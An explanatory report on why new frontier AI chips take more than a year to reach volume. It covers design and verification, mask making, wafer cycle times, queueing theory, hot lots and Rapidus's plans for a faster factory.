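# Hardware lead times for frontier AI chips: why a new chip takes more than a year to reach volume, and what that means for the growth of compute

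## From a finished design to a working AI chip: the stages and three kinds of delay

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor specialized for the large amounts of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Leading examples are Nvidia's Blackwell processors, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. AI companies install tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centers. The resulting computing power, or "compute", is one of the most important inputs to AI development.

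In the chip industry, lead time is the time from a decision or an order to the resulting delivery, and it depends heavily on which decision and which delivery are meant. A company that orders more of a chip already on the market may get it in about half a year. A team that has just finished designing a new chip will usually wait a year or more to see it in large numbers. A manufacturer that decides to build a new factory needs several years. Because all three are called "lead time", it is easy to apply a figure for one to another by mistake.

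### Who makes an AI chip

Most companies that design AI chips do not manufacture them. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs, and it makes nearly all of the world's AI chips. Its most complex machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest patterns on a chip, and TSMC buys them from the Dutch company ASML, the only maker.

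*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) follows an Nvidia accelerator through its supply chain. Nvidia controls the architecture and software, and prepares the layout with specialized design programs and some ready-made circuit blocks from other firms. TSMC may make the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the memory. A packaging line then joins the processor and memory, and a contract manufacturer such as Hon Hai or Wistron builds the result into a server.

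### The route in order

**Architecture and design.** The chip designer decides what the chip must do, how much power it may draw and how large it may be. Early on, the designer also picks a node, a generation of manufacturing process such as TSMC's N3 or N2. That choice is hard to reverse because the foundry supplies a kit of rules and models for each node, and engineers fit the whole layout to them. Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026) report in *The EDA Primer* that the foundry's biggest customers see early versions of the kit three or more years before the process enters production. Engineers then describe the chip's behavior in code, and software turns the code into a map of logic gates and wires. The policy institute IAPS estimates in its introduction *How AI Chips Are Made* that all this takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip.

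**Verification.** While the designers work, a second, often larger group of engineers checks that the design does what it should. They simulate it on millions of random inputs and prove some properties mathematically. Wong and colleagues put this work at up to 70% of a project's total effort. Teams spend this much effort because a mistake that takes an afternoon to fix in code takes months to fix in silicon.

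**Tape-out.** After the layout passes its final checks, the designer sends it to the foundry for mask making. The name comes from the magnetic tape that once carried the file.

**Masks.** A mask is a patterned plate that carries one layer of the design, like a stencil. Mask makers write the pattern with a beam of electrons or light, etch it and inspect it for flaws. A chip needs a set of masks, which costs tens of millions of dollars for an advanced node.

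**Wafer processing.** The foundry builds chips on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon that are usually 300 millimeters across. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines light through a mask, etches away material where the pattern allows, and repeats the process for each layer. The transistors come first, and the metal wiring goes on top. Each wafer carries many copies of the chip, called dies. The thousands of steps involved take three to four months, according to Wong and colleagues.

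**First samples and debugging.** The first wafers of a new design are only for testing. The designer can save several weeks by paying for a hot lot, a batch that gets priority at every machine. Engineers mount the sample chips on test boards and look for faults by running software that colleagues wrote on emulators while the wafers were being made. Some faults can be fixed in software, but others require a respin, a corrected version of the chip that needs some or all of its masks made again. Respins are common. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects succeeded with their first silicon.

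**Qualification.** Before large-scale production, the designer has to show that the chip will last. Engineers run samples hot for days at a time to bring out early failures, and partners try samples in their own systems. The foundry can then start production wafers, which take as many months to process as the samples did. A new design therefore passes through the factory at least twice before anyone can buy it, and a third time if it needs a respin. This is much of the reason a new chip takes longer than a repeat order.

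**Packaging.** Workers test the finished wafers and cut them into dies. The yield, which is the share of chips that work well enough to sell, tends to start low and rise with experience. Designers rescue some flawed dies by switching off the bad parts, and hardly any Nvidia processor leaves the factory with all its units enabled. The usable dies go into a package with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies and sits right beside the processor. Joining several dies in one package is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's main version for AI chips is CoWoS. AMD's MI455X, for instance, combines twelve logic dies from two nodes with its memory. Packaging can't begin until the memory is ready, so an HBM shortage can delay processors that are otherwise complete.

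**Testing.** Every packaged chip then goes through electrical, heat and functional tests. Intel's *How Silicon Die Become Chip Packages* (2025) describes assembly and test as the second half of semiconductor manufacturing. This half usually happens in a different plant from the first.

**Ramp and installation.** During the ramp, output starts small and climbs toward the planned level as yields improve and suppliers catch up. Server builders put the chips on boards and the boards in racks. The racks then go to a data center, which must have the power and cooling to run them.

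In practice these stages overlap. Software teams start work long before there is a chip, and engineers go back to the chip's design code when they find problems with the layout.

### What it means for a design to be fixed

People in the industry sometimes say that the chips of a coming year are already fixed, which can mean, among other things, that their functions are frozen. Designers freeze a chip's functions some months before tape-out, and after that they accept only bug fixes that pass a formal review. A new idea about how an AI chip should work that comes a week after the freeze normally has to wait for the next chip.

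Changes are still possible after tape-out, but they are much more expensive. Designers scatter spare logic gates across a chip so that they can fix small faults later by wiring in a few of the spares, which means replacing only the masks for some metal layers. The chip's version then changes from A0 to A1. A larger fault requires new design work, new verification and usually a full new mask set, and the version changes from A0 to B0. Either way, the factory must process wafers again with the new masks.

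Once the design of next year's chip is fixed, its architecture and node are settled. Until late in the process, though, the designer can still improve the chip's software, choose its clock speed and decide how many of its cores to enable. The number of chips may also be undecided, at least until someone commits the wafers, memory and packaging to make them.

### Three delays

Suppose that in January an AI company orders 20,000 more of chip A, which TSMC already makes for it. The same month, its engineers tape out chip B, a new design for the same factory lines. The company also signs a contract for so many chips a month that TSMC must build another factory to supply them.

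Chip A needs no design work and no new masks. If TSMC has room on its lines, it starts the wafers in January and finishes them in April or May. Epoch AI estimates that testing and cutting the wafers takes one to four weeks, and that packaging, assembly and final testing take about eight more. The company has its chips between June and early August.

Chip B has no masks in January. On a good schedule, the first samples arrive in spring and engineers spend the summer testing them. Production wafers start around the end of summer, and the first chips for sale appear the following winter, with large numbers some months later. One respin could push everything back into the next summer. Building the factory typically takes three to five years, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review by an international group of experts.

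"Chips take more than a year" is therefore false for chip A, true for chip B if we count the time until it is made in large numbers, and a serious understatement for the factory. We can call these three waits the "repeat-order delay", the "new-design delay" and the "new-capacity delay".

#### The repeat-order delay

The work on chip A takes half a year, but the actual wait can be shorter or longer. Suppliers often hold finished chips or finished but uncut wafers, and an order filled from stock skips most of the route. For this reason, most orders arrive in less than a full manufacturing cycle, according to *Understanding Lead Times*, a guide from ECIA, a trade association for electronic components.

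The wait is longer when production has stopped. In July 2025 the US government let Nvidia resume selling the H20, an older and weaker chip, to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said restarting the supply chain would take nine months, according to The Standard's *Nvidia orders 300000 H20 chips from TSMC due to robust China demand*. In Engineering Review's fuller version of the remark, the nine months run from placing wafer orders to delivering "finished computing products". That includes work done after the bare chip is made, which probably explains part of the gap between nine months and six.

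Shortage matters more than the other two kinds of delay. *Nvidia B300 Orders Now Face Waits of Up to 40 Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) cites Taiwanese press reports from November 2026 that new orders for Nvidia's B300 chip take 26 to 40 weeks to arrive, while racks of the related GB300 take only 14 to 26. A rack takes more work than a chip, and 14 weeks is too short to turn a bare wafer into a finished rack, so at least some of those racks must contain chips that Nvidia had started before the customer ordered. The waits seem to depend a good deal on how Nvidia allocates its supply.

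Further up the supply chain, the wait for wafers can exceed a year even for an established process. Tsai (2026) reported this for TSMC's 3-nanometer node in June 2026, in *TSMC 3nm lead times surpass one year as Samsung faces Intel*. Customers are waiting for their turn in production, since the wafers take less than a year to process. Those who reserved a place earlier, or who can persuade TSMC to move others back, need not wait as long.

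That kind of advantage can't help all buyers at once, because when production lines are full, any extra chips one company gets would otherwise have gone to another. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an estimate that a single company may own between 10% and 40% of the world's data-center AI chips, and notes that the largest AI companies can keep growing for a while by taking a bigger share. The world's total computing power rises only if factories make more chips or each chip does more.

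#### The new-design delay

OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, shows roughly how long a new design takes when a rich company is in a hurry. OpenAI (2026) announced in June that the chip had gone "from design to production in nine months", with help from its own AI models, but according to the body of the announcement, the nine months end at tape-out. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), analysts who visited OpenAI's labs, count about 16 months to the same tape-out because they start from the hiring of the first team members in mid-2024. Both figures may well be right. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom built Jalapeño inference processor* gives a rule of thumb of a year and a half to two years for designing a custom chip from scratch, and adds that OpenAI's partner Broadcom reuses a lot of circuitry from one customer's chip to the next.

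If the work began in mid-2024 and took 16 months, the tape-out fell around the autumn of 2025. In June 2026 OpenAI had engineering samples running in the lab and planned the first deployment for the end of the year. So even one of the fastest design projects on record had roughly a year between tape-out and planned first use, with the ramp still to follow. Wang describes chip development as having separate clocks for producing a candidate design, establishing that it is acceptable, and doing the physical work. AI tools have sped up the first the most, but a faster design does not by itself shorten wafer processing.

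#### The new-capacity delay

Total output of AI chips depends on whichever input is scarcest, which can change from year to year, so adding capacity doesn't always require a new wafer factory. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced processor dies. Chip makers could have taken wafers from phones and laptops that year, but they would have had no way to package them.

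Packaging and testing lines are generally quicker to add than wafer factories, but buyers still have to pay well in advance. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billion-dollar deals that Nvidia announced in October 2026 with six suppliers of packaging, testing and related parts. The extra supply arrives from 2027 through 2028. Nvidia is in effect deciding now how many chips it can sell in those years, including chips its engineers have not finished designing.

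### Kinds of evidence

No public record follows AI chips from order to delivery, so estimates of these delays must draw on several kinds of evidence. Engineers and queueing theorists can explain why a wafer needs months and how the wait grows as a factory fills up. Industry surveys give typical times for masks and typical rates of failure, but they depend on what companies choose to report. A design software vendor sponsored the survey behind Wang's 14%, and Wang warns against inferring causes from its year-to-year changes. Yield statistics show how quickly manufacturers learn to make a new product well.

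The histories of particular chips are more concrete, but there are few of them, and companies do not always announce a tape-out. Executives often give the missing dates to investors and reporters, though an executive who talks about lead times may be trying to reassure customers or get them to order early.

Forecasters combine all of this into models of total supply, and small differences in how they define a stage can shift their estimates. Epoch AI puts the making of processor dies about 16 weeks before a chip ships in one place, but elsewhere uses 10 weeks, counted from when the wafer is complete. Treating both figures as the length of the same stage would introduce a six-week error.

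## Mask making: the steps, and the times that mask shops report

A factory can't print any layer of a new chip until it has the mask for that layer, so mask making comes right after tape-out. A mask is a quartz plate six inches square and about a quarter of an inch thick. A leading-edge chip needs more than 100, according to Intel (2026), and Nvidia's H100 needs 89, according to Electronic Design. The number doesn't rise with every node, because one EUV mask can often replace two or three older masks for the same layer. Aki Fujimura, who runs the mask-software company D2S, says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Mask Economics Shape High-NA EUV Adoption* that some chips already needed over 100 masks before EUV.

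### From layout to finished plate

The light that prints most layers has a wavelength of 193 nanometers, several times the size of the smallest features it prints, so the pattern blurs, rounding corners and shortening lines. Software compensates by distorting the layout in advance. It lengthens the ends of lines, adjusts the corners and adds tiny shapes that sharpen nearby features but don't print. A newer method, inverse lithography, starts from the pattern the engineers want on the wafer and works backward to a mask that would produce it. The resulting shapes are often curved.

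Nvidia, which sells processors for this computing work, said in 2024 that a typical mask set can take 30 million hours of CPU time or more, which is about a month on 40,000 CPUs. According to Nvidia figures reported by Electronic Design, a single H100 mask takes up to half a month on CPUs and eight hours on GPUs. TSMC was moving the GPU version into production in late 2024, so this step has probably become shorter for the newest chips.

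Next, the mask shop converts the corrected layout into instructions for its writing machine, usually by splitting the shapes into simpler pieces. It makes a further correction for distortions that writing and etching will introduce. The files can reach terabytes in size.

The shop then takes a blank, which is a plate with a light-blocking film and a coating called resist on top. It draws the pattern in the resist with an electron beam, though a laser is good enough for coarser masks. Technicians develop the resist and etch away the film that it no longer protects.

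Inspection matters more for a mask than for a wafer because a flaw in the mask can print on every wafer made with it. Harry Levinson, a lithography consultant, describes the process in *Mask Technology Faces A New Set Of Challenges*, a 2026 Semiconductor Engineering panel discussion. The shop inspects the mask, confirms which defects are real, repairs them, confirms the repairs, and may have to repeat the process. Levinson considers this the biggest bottleneck in mask making now that mask writing is faster.

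Finally, the shop cleans the mask and usually mounts a pellicle, a thin transparent film that sits a few millimeters from the pattern. Dust that lands on the pellicle is out of focus and doesn't print. After one more inspection, the mask goes to the wafer factory.

### EUV masks and multi-beam writers

An older mask works like a slide in a projector, with light passing through the clear quartz. EUV light can't pass through quartz, so an EUV mask is a mirror, made of very thin layers of molybdenum and silicon, with a pattern of absorbing material on it. A flaw buried in those layers can spoil the reflection, and the shop may have no way to repair it. Glen Scheid of the memory maker Micron explained on the 2026 panel that shops therefore map the flaws in each blank so that the pattern can avoid them. An EUV order can't begin until this is done.

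Inspectors also find defects that don't matter on the wafer, and they have to sort these from the ones that do. Sayan, Rodriguez and colleagues describe this problem at Intel's mask shop in *EUV Reticles at the Inflection Point*, and hope that AI will help with the sorting and shorten the cycle.

EUV pellicles also block some light. The light crosses the film twice, on its way to the mask and back, so a pellicle that lets through 90% of the light delivers only 81%. Fujimura said in *Mask Complexity, Cost, And Change*, a 2025 Semiconductor Engineering panel, that EUV pellicles might need replacing once a week, with a new inspection each time. Micron does without them, but has to clean its masks more often and have duplicates ready so its machines can keep printing. Levinson thought the maker of a large GPU would probably still want pellicles, because a single speck can ruin a big die. Most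 of this upkeep adds to the cost of production without delaying the first wafers.

EUV also lengthened mask writing times, which were already a problem. Older electron-beam writers use a single beam to stamp one small rectangle at a time, so the writing time is roughly the number of stamps multiplied by the time per stamp. Finer patterns need more stamps, and the less sensitive resists that give sharper edges need a longer exposure for each stamp. By 2016 the hardest masks took more than 30 hours to write, while the industry wanted to write them in under 24.

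A multi-beam writer sweeps the plate with many tiny beams, switching each one on and off as it goes. Its writing time depends on the area and the exposure, and hardly at all on how complicated the pattern is. Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer (2026), in *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing*, describe a machine with 590,000 beams and say it cuts the writing time for 2-nanometer EUV masks by more than a factor of ten. They work for IMS Nanofabrication, which makes the machine, but in a 2023 industry survey, 95% of respondents agreed that EUV masks need multi-beam writers.

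### What mask makers reported

The best public figures on mask times come from the eBeam Initiative, an industry group that promotes electron-beam technology. From 2015 to 2020 it ran an annual survey in which mask makers anonymously reported how many masks they had made and how long the work took.

Ten mask makers surveyed in 2017 reported an average turnaround of almost 12 days for masks at the 7- to 10-nanometer nodes, according to Semiconductor Digest's *eBeam Initiative surveys report increased optimism for EUV and new photomask trends*. Data preparation took over 21 hours of that time, and data errors were the most common reason customers returned masks. The average turnaround for 28-nanometer masks was only six days, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Survey*. In 2019, 11 companies reported on 599,536 masks and gave an average of 11 days for the 7- to 10-nanometer nodes, according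 to Semiconductor Engineering. Only 2,789 of those masks, less than half a percent, were for EUV.

The 2020 survey covered 558,834 masks from ten companies. TMCnet (2020) reported an average writing time of 12.14 hours on multi-beam machines and an EUV mask yield of 91%. The yield had been 64.3% in 2017 and 74% in 2019. The multi-beam writing time was longer than the 8.64 hours that single-beam writers averaged in the 2019 survey, probably because shops were giving the new machines their hardest masks.

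Even a 91% yield leaves a good deal of rework. If a chip needs 20 EUV masks and each has a 91% chance of coming out right, the chance that all 20 succeed at the first attempt is 0.91^20, or about 15%. At the 2017 yield, that chance would have been practically zero.

These figures predate the 3- and 2-nanometer nodes now used for leading chips, which have more EUV layers. In its latest survey, the eBeam Initiative (2025) asked people at 51 companies for opinions and predictions rather than measured times. They ranked mask writing as the top priority for investment in 2026, closely followed by inspection and repair, so others in the industry may not share Levinson's view of the bottleneck. Machine makers' figures suggest that the writing time per mask has changed little, because the machines have become faster but the patterns have become harder to write. The Japanese firm NuFlare planned a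 10-hour writing time for its newest mask writer, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development*.

The most recent figures for whole orders come from Photronics' *Form 10-K* (2025). Photronics, one of the largest independent mask makers, earns much of its revenue from orders that it ships between one day and three weeks after receiving them. When demand is high, its backlog for some products can grow to two or three months. Many of its masks are for displays or older chips, though, so the lower end of the range is a poor guide to how long masks for a new AI processor take.

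We can't determine how long an AI chip's masks take from a voluntary, anonymous survey. Chipmakers' own mask shops produce most EUV masks, and outsiders can't tell whether TSMC's shop took part. The respondents also changed from year to year, so some of the improvement in EUV yield may come from different companies answering. An average also doesn't show how long the slowest mask took, which matters because one missing mask is enough to stop a wafer.

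It is also unclear when the 12 days start. Nvidia's figures imply that optical correction could take two weeks per mask in those years, which would hardly fit inside a 12-day average, so the mask makers probably started counting once they had the corrected layout.

### A few weeks of the year

If a chip needs 100 masks and each takes 12 hours to write, writing them all takes 1,200 machine-hours. Running nonstop, one mask writer would need 50 days and ten would need five. But writing is a small part of the total time. In a 12-day turnaround, 12 hours of writing and 21 hours of data preparation leave more than ten days for everything else, including waiting for the next machine.

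Wafers can start before the mask set is complete, because the factory initially needs only the masks for the first layers. Photronics sometimes has to deliver the first several masks within 24 hours of receiving the design data. Suppose a given mask is ready *m* days after the mask shop receives the data, and the wafers need it *t* days after they start. The earliest the wafers can start without later waiting for a mask, counted in days from when the shop receives the data, is the largest value of *m* − *t* across all the masks.

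At one layer a day, wafers with 100 layers would take a little over three months, which is realistic. If every mask takes 12 days and the shop makes them in the order the factory needs them, wafers can start on day 12. Even a single mask writer is enough, because it finishes two masks a day while the wafers use only one. The 50 days of writing therefore overlap with wafer processing and don't delay it.

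A failed mask delays production most when it is for an early layer. If the shop rejects the fifth mask on day 12 and takes another 12 days to replace it, wafers that started on day 12 reach the fifth layer on day 16 and wait there for eight days. The same failure at the sixtieth layer would cause no delay. The transistor layers are made first, and some of them need the most difficult masks. Scheid warned that late EUV masks can "severely bottleneck the end product".

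On these assumptions, mask making delays a new chip by about two or three weeks, and perhaps by a month or more if the optical correction is slow. A long queue at the mask shop could lengthen the delay. TrendForce reported in 2025 that South Korean mask makers were running at over 90% of capacity with full order books. Chips whose masks come from a foundry's own shop avoid that queue, but their timing depends on the foundry's priorities.

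### The price of a mask set

The price of a mask set rises steeply with each node. SemiAnalysis' *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance* (2022) put it at hundreds of thousands of dollars for 90- to 45-nanometer chips, over $1 million at 28 nanometers and over $10 million at 7. It forecast that sets at 3 nanometers would approach $40 million. Levinson used a lower range of $10 million to $20 million for complex chips in *Disruptive Changes Ahead For Photomasks?*, a 2025 Semiconductor Engineering panel. Outsiders can't easily settle the difference. Chan-Uk Jeon, who used to run a mask shop at Samsung, said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations As Key* (2025) that "nobody knows" the price of masks for the most advanced products in development.

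A second mask set can be a serious expense for a start-up. SemiAnalysis had worked with several start-ups that brought out 7-nanometer chips for $50 million to $75 million in total, so replacing a $10 million set would add 13% to 20% to the total. Start-ups therefore have good reason to delay tape-out while they check the design again. Fujimura said that a new AI chip company would normally prove its design on a cheaper, older process first.

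Large companies are also cautious, mainly because they could lose time. Levinson compared the mask set to a tax on a product whose design may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Christopher Progler of Photronics said on the same panel that speed often matters more to customers than price.

Intel's Sapphire Rapids server processor shows why. Its first version powered on in June 2020, and by mid-2022 Intel was on the twelfth and still hadn't finished. SemiAnalysis judged that Intel could easily afford the masks because it sells so many chips, but that the delays were hurting its position against competitors. Replacing only some of the masks, as Nvidia did with Blackwell, costs less, but each new version still takes a few months.

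## Why a wafer spends months in the factory: process steps and queues

Once the first masks are ready, the foundry can start processing wafers, and each wafer spends months in the factory. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for US chip companies, put this cycle time at about 12 weeks on average and up to 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to the engineering site EmbeddedRelated. Wafers spend most of that time waiting for machines. Since a new design goes through the factory at least twice, cycle time makes up a large part of the year or more that a new chip takes to reach volume.

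### One layer, step by step

A mask layer is one pass of patterning, together with the steps that prepare for it and finish it. For a layer of copper wiring, a deposition machine first covers the wafer with a thin insulating film. Another machine spreads liquid resist over the film and bakes it. A scanner shines light through the mask and prints the pattern on one small rectangle of the wafer at a time. A developer dissolves the resist that the light has changed, and an etching machine uses a reactive gas to cut trenches into the film left bare. Cleaning machines strip off the remaining resist and rinse away the residue. Then the factory fills the trenches with copper and polishes the wafer flat for the next layer.

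Along the way, measuring machines check that the lines have the right width and sit in the right place. The best time to find a mistake is just after development, when the factory can still wash off the resist and print the pattern again, because etching usually makes the mistake permanent.

The transistor layers at the bottom go through the same patterning steps, but the steps between them differ. For example, machines often shoot ions into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity, and furnaces then heat the wafer to repair the crystal. The Semiconductor Industry Association counts up to 1,400 steps for a whole wafer, or about 15 per layer for a chip with 90 layers.

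The factory has to make the layers one at a time, because each rests on the one below and the scanner has to line up every new pattern with what is already there. The wiring also has to come after the transistors, because the transistor steps need temperatures that would ruin copper wiring. To work in parallel, chip makers have to build parts on separate wafers and join them afterwards, as they do with processors and memory.

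Exposure is quick. By 2017 a good scanner could expose 275 wafers an hour, or one every 13 seconds, according to Semiconductor Engineering. Real factories get less out of their scanners. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, allowed 50 scanners for a model factory that starts 50,000 wafers a month. If each wafer needs 60 exposures, each scanner handles about 82 wafers an hour, or one every 44 seconds. Robert Leachman, a Berkeley professor who studies chip factories, used a round figure of one minute per wafer.

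Wafers travel in lots, usually of 25, in a sealed box that an overhead vehicle carries from machine to machine. No wafer can leave a machine until the whole lot has finished. Leachman estimated that a lot could take 45 minutes at the scanner and its attached resist machines, so a wafer that needs one minute of exposure spends much of the remaining time waiting for the other 24.

Other machines are slower. A polishing machine handles 60 to 80 wafers an hour, according to an engineer in the SemiWiki forum discussion *Durations of process steps?*. Some furnaces take several lots at once, so the first lot to arrive may have to wait for others to fill the load. After each step, the lot moves to the next machine and waits in a queue. In total, each layer takes about a day.

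### From days per layer to months

Factory managers usually measure speed in days per mask layer. In 2017 Leachman said that factories took 1 to 1.5 days per layer on average, and that the best took 0.8. A leading-edge chip has about 80 to 100 layers, so its cycle time at the average speed is 80 to 150 days. Nvidia's H100 has 89 masks, so it would take 89 to 134 days at the average speed and 71 days in one of the best factories.

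Leachman's figures are almost ten years old, and several others from the same period, collected in an EmbeddedRelated article, are slower. The chief technology officer of the foundry GlobalFoundries gave 1.5 days per layer in 2017, and Alvin Loke, then an engineer at Qualcomm, gave 1.5 to 2 days in 2019. A survey by the consultancy IC Knowledge found an average of 2.5 days in 2010. The article describes Leachman's figures as slightly optimistic and estimates 1 to 2 days, probably nearer 2.

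Leachman's range seems to fit the newest chips better. At 2 days per layer, an H100 wafer with 89 layers would take 178 days, or almost six months, which is longer than recent sources give for advanced processes. For the same number of layers, the industry association's 14 to 20 weeks is equivalent to 1.1–1.6 days per layer, and the three to four months that Wong and colleagues reported in 2026 is equivalent to 1–1.4 days. Some of the slower figures come from older or smaller factories, which tend to have less automation.

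The number of layers in a chip has grown faster than factories have sped up. The MOS 6502, a popular processor from 1975, needed only seven masks and took two to eight weeks to make. Leachman said that although factories had become much better run, "it takes much longer to make chips".

Cycle times would probably be even longer without EUV. The repeated passes it replaced could take 60 operations for a single difficult layer. Michael Lercel of ASML, which sells the EUV machines, expected them to cut the cycle time at 7 nanometers by at least a month. A commenter on the article objected that EUV scanners process far fewer wafers a day than older scanners, which would offset some of the time saved unless factories bought more of them.

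Cycle time is longest when a process node is new and falls as engineers gain experience with it, so the first AI chips made on a new node may take longer than these averages.

### Wafers in process

Factory planners use a simple relation called Little's law, after the American operations researcher John Little:

wafers in process = output rate × cycle time

A factory that finishes 100,000 wafers a month with a cycle time of four months therefore has 400,000 unfinished wafers. The law holds for any order of processing lots, as long as the factory starts and finishes wafers at the same average rate. During a ramp, when the factory starts more wafers than it finishes, the law is only approximate.

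Little's law also shows that shortening the cycle time doesn't by itself raise output. Suppose the factory cuts its cycle time to two months without adding capacity. It now holds only 200,000 wafers at a time, and customers with new designs get their samples two months earlier, but it still finishes 100,000 wafers a month. A factory that is already full also can't raise its output by starting more wafers, because the extra wafers join the queues and everyone waits longer.

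### Why the queues are so long

The British mathematician John Kingman worked out in 1961 roughly how long jobs wait for a busy machine. His approximation is

wait ≈ *t* × *u*/(1 − *u*) × (*a*² + *s*²)/2

where *t* is the average processing time and *u* is the machine's utilization, the share of the time it is busy. The other two quantities describe irregularity: *a* is the standard deviation of the time between arrivals divided by its average, and *s* is the same ratio for processing times. Both are 0 if everything runs like clockwork. They are about 1 if arrivals and processing times are highly random.

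With ordinary variability, taken here as *a* = *s* = 1, the last factor equals 1. The average wait is then 4 times the processing time at 80% utilization, 9 times at 90% and 19 times at 95%.

The wait grows so steeply because a busy machine has little spare time to catch up. Suppose a breakdown leaves a machine with a ten-hour backlog. At 80% utilization, new lots bring 48 minutes of work every hour, so the machine can work off 12 minutes of the backlog each hour and clear it in 50 hours. At 95%, it works off only three minutes each hour and needs 200 hours, and it will often break down again before it has finished.

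A bottling plant can run close to full capacity without such queues because its bottles arrive at regular intervals and visit each machine once. A chip factory is much less regular. Its lots return to the same machines dozens of times, so a scanner may get one lot on its fifth layer and then another on its sixtieth. Its machines also need frequent attention. According to a member of the SemiWiki forum, the problems are minor faults rather than breakdowns, but someone still has to intervene.

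FabTime (2023), which sells software for managing cycle time, polled LinkedIn users about other causes of irregularity, leaving out breakdowns because it already knew they mattered a lot. The mix of different products got the most votes from the 55 people who responded, just ahead of holds, when a factory stops a batch of wafers because of, for example, a suspicious measurement.

Kingman's approximation is for a single machine, and real factories do better because several machines can share a queue. At 90% utilization and with the same variability, the average wait falls from 9 times the processing time to about 4 times if two machines share the work, and to about 2 times if four do. But the machines have to be interchangeable. Engineers must show that a machine's results are good enough before it is approved for a step, and even a large factory may have only one approved machine for some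 steps. FabTime recommends having at least two approved machines for every step, and ideally three or four.

This agrees quite well with what people in the industry report. The engineer in the SemiWiki discussion said that average cycle time is 2.5 to 3.5 times what it would be in an empty factory. If a layer takes 24 hours, about 7 to 10 of those hours are processing and the rest are waiting. A contributor to another SemiWiki discussion put waiting at over 95% of the total. The two estimates may differ because a batch of wafers can be in process while most of the wafers in it sit idle in their box.

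### Why factories keep their machines busy anyway

Lercel pointed out that a factory with very low utilization can run at nearly the bare processing time, so in principle any foundry could shorten its cycle time immediately by accepting fewer orders. It could also buy more machines. Going from 90% to 80% utilization with the same output takes 12.5% more machines, which would cost another $2 billion if the factory's existing equipment cost $16 billion.

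Foundries rarely choose either, because the machines lose value whether or not they are working. Queues also protect a factory from small interruptions. If an etching machine stops for an hour, the machines after it can keep processing the lots already waiting. According to one member of the forum, the first rule is to keep the lithography machines supplied, because they are the most expensive.

The best balance between cycle time and factory utilization depends on the product. A company that makes simple diodes may not care about cycle time and can run its factory at full capacity. A foundry has to respond to changing orders, and engineers working on any new process want results quickly so that they can fix whatever is lowering the yield. One contributor to the forum argued that foundries underrate speed and that those with spare capacity should compete on it.

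Demand for AI chips currently gives foundries a reason to keep their factories full, even though this slows each wafer down. Customers for TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers were already waiting more than a year in mid-2026, mostly for a place in production. If TSMC left a tenth of its capacity idle, wafers would finish some weeks sooner once started, but the queue to start production would get longer.

### Hot lots

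A foundry can still speed up a few wafers by running them as hot lots. Reports of the time saved vary widely. One reply to jms_embedded's forum thread, *Primary contributors to wafer fab cycle time (which process steps?)*, put it at about 30 days. Another forum member's company paid TSMC $2.5 million to get a lot of 5-nanometer chips ten days sooner, perhaps compared with wafers that already had some priority. Koike (2025), in a presentation for the Japanese foundry Rapidus, gave a standard cycle time of 120 days with conventional methods and 50 days for a "super hot" lot, a saving of 70 days.

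The $2.5 million added less than 20% to the company's mask costs and less than 5% to the total cost of developing the chip. That can be worth paying for a company with an important deadline. By Koike's figures, a new design that uses a hot lot for its samples and ordinary lots for production spends 170 days in wafer processing instead of 240.

Foundries don't process every wafer this way, because a hot lot saves time by making other lots wait longer. In one example from FabTime, a hot lot jumped ahead of about 25 lots waiting for a group of lithography machines and delayed each of them by 0.8 hours. If all the lots take about equally long, the hot lot saved 25 × 0.8 = 20 hours of waiting and the others lost 20 hours between them, so the total waiting time stayed the same.

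In practice, speeding up a hot lot delays other lots by more time in total than it saves. The factory may hold machines idle for hours until the hot lot arrives, which lowers total output. The contributor who gave the 30-day figure called hot lots a nightmare for the factory manager, because tens of other lots each lose a few days and their owners complain. Hot lots also delay each other. In FabTime's data, their waits were very short, but most of that time was spent waiting for other hot lots. These waits lengthen as the number of hot lots grows, and if every lot were hot, none would have priority. Foundries therefore sell only a few hot-lot slots a month.

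### Rapidus and the 50-day wafer

Rapidus is trying to shorten the cycle for all its wafers by designing the factory differently. Eight Japanese companies, including Toyota and Sony, founded it in 2022 to make 2-nanometer chips with technology licensed from IBM. The Japanese government has put in more than ¥2.35 trillion. Koike, who runs the company, told the Hot Chips conference in August 2025 that it aimed to cut the standard cycle time to 50 days, from the usual 120, and to finish hot lots in 15 days.

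van Gerven (2025), in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*, called the 15-day promise unprecedented. The proper comparison is with the 50 days that Koike gave for a conventional hot lot, so Rapidus is promising to make urgent wafers a little over three times as fast. Both targets are still very ambitious. For a chip with 90 layers, 50 days is about 13 hours per layer, and 15 days is only four.

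Rapidus's main idea is to process wafers one at a time at every step. Conventional factories combine single-wafer machines with furnaces and cleaning baths that take large batches. Lots wait until a batch is full, and when it is done they all reach the next machine together. This makes arrivals more irregular, which raises *a* in Kingman's formula and lengthens the queues. Without batch machines, smaller lots also make more sense, so each wafer spends less time waiting for the rest of its lot. Rapidus also plans to move wafers on a grid like those in automated warehouses, because overhead tracks can get congested.

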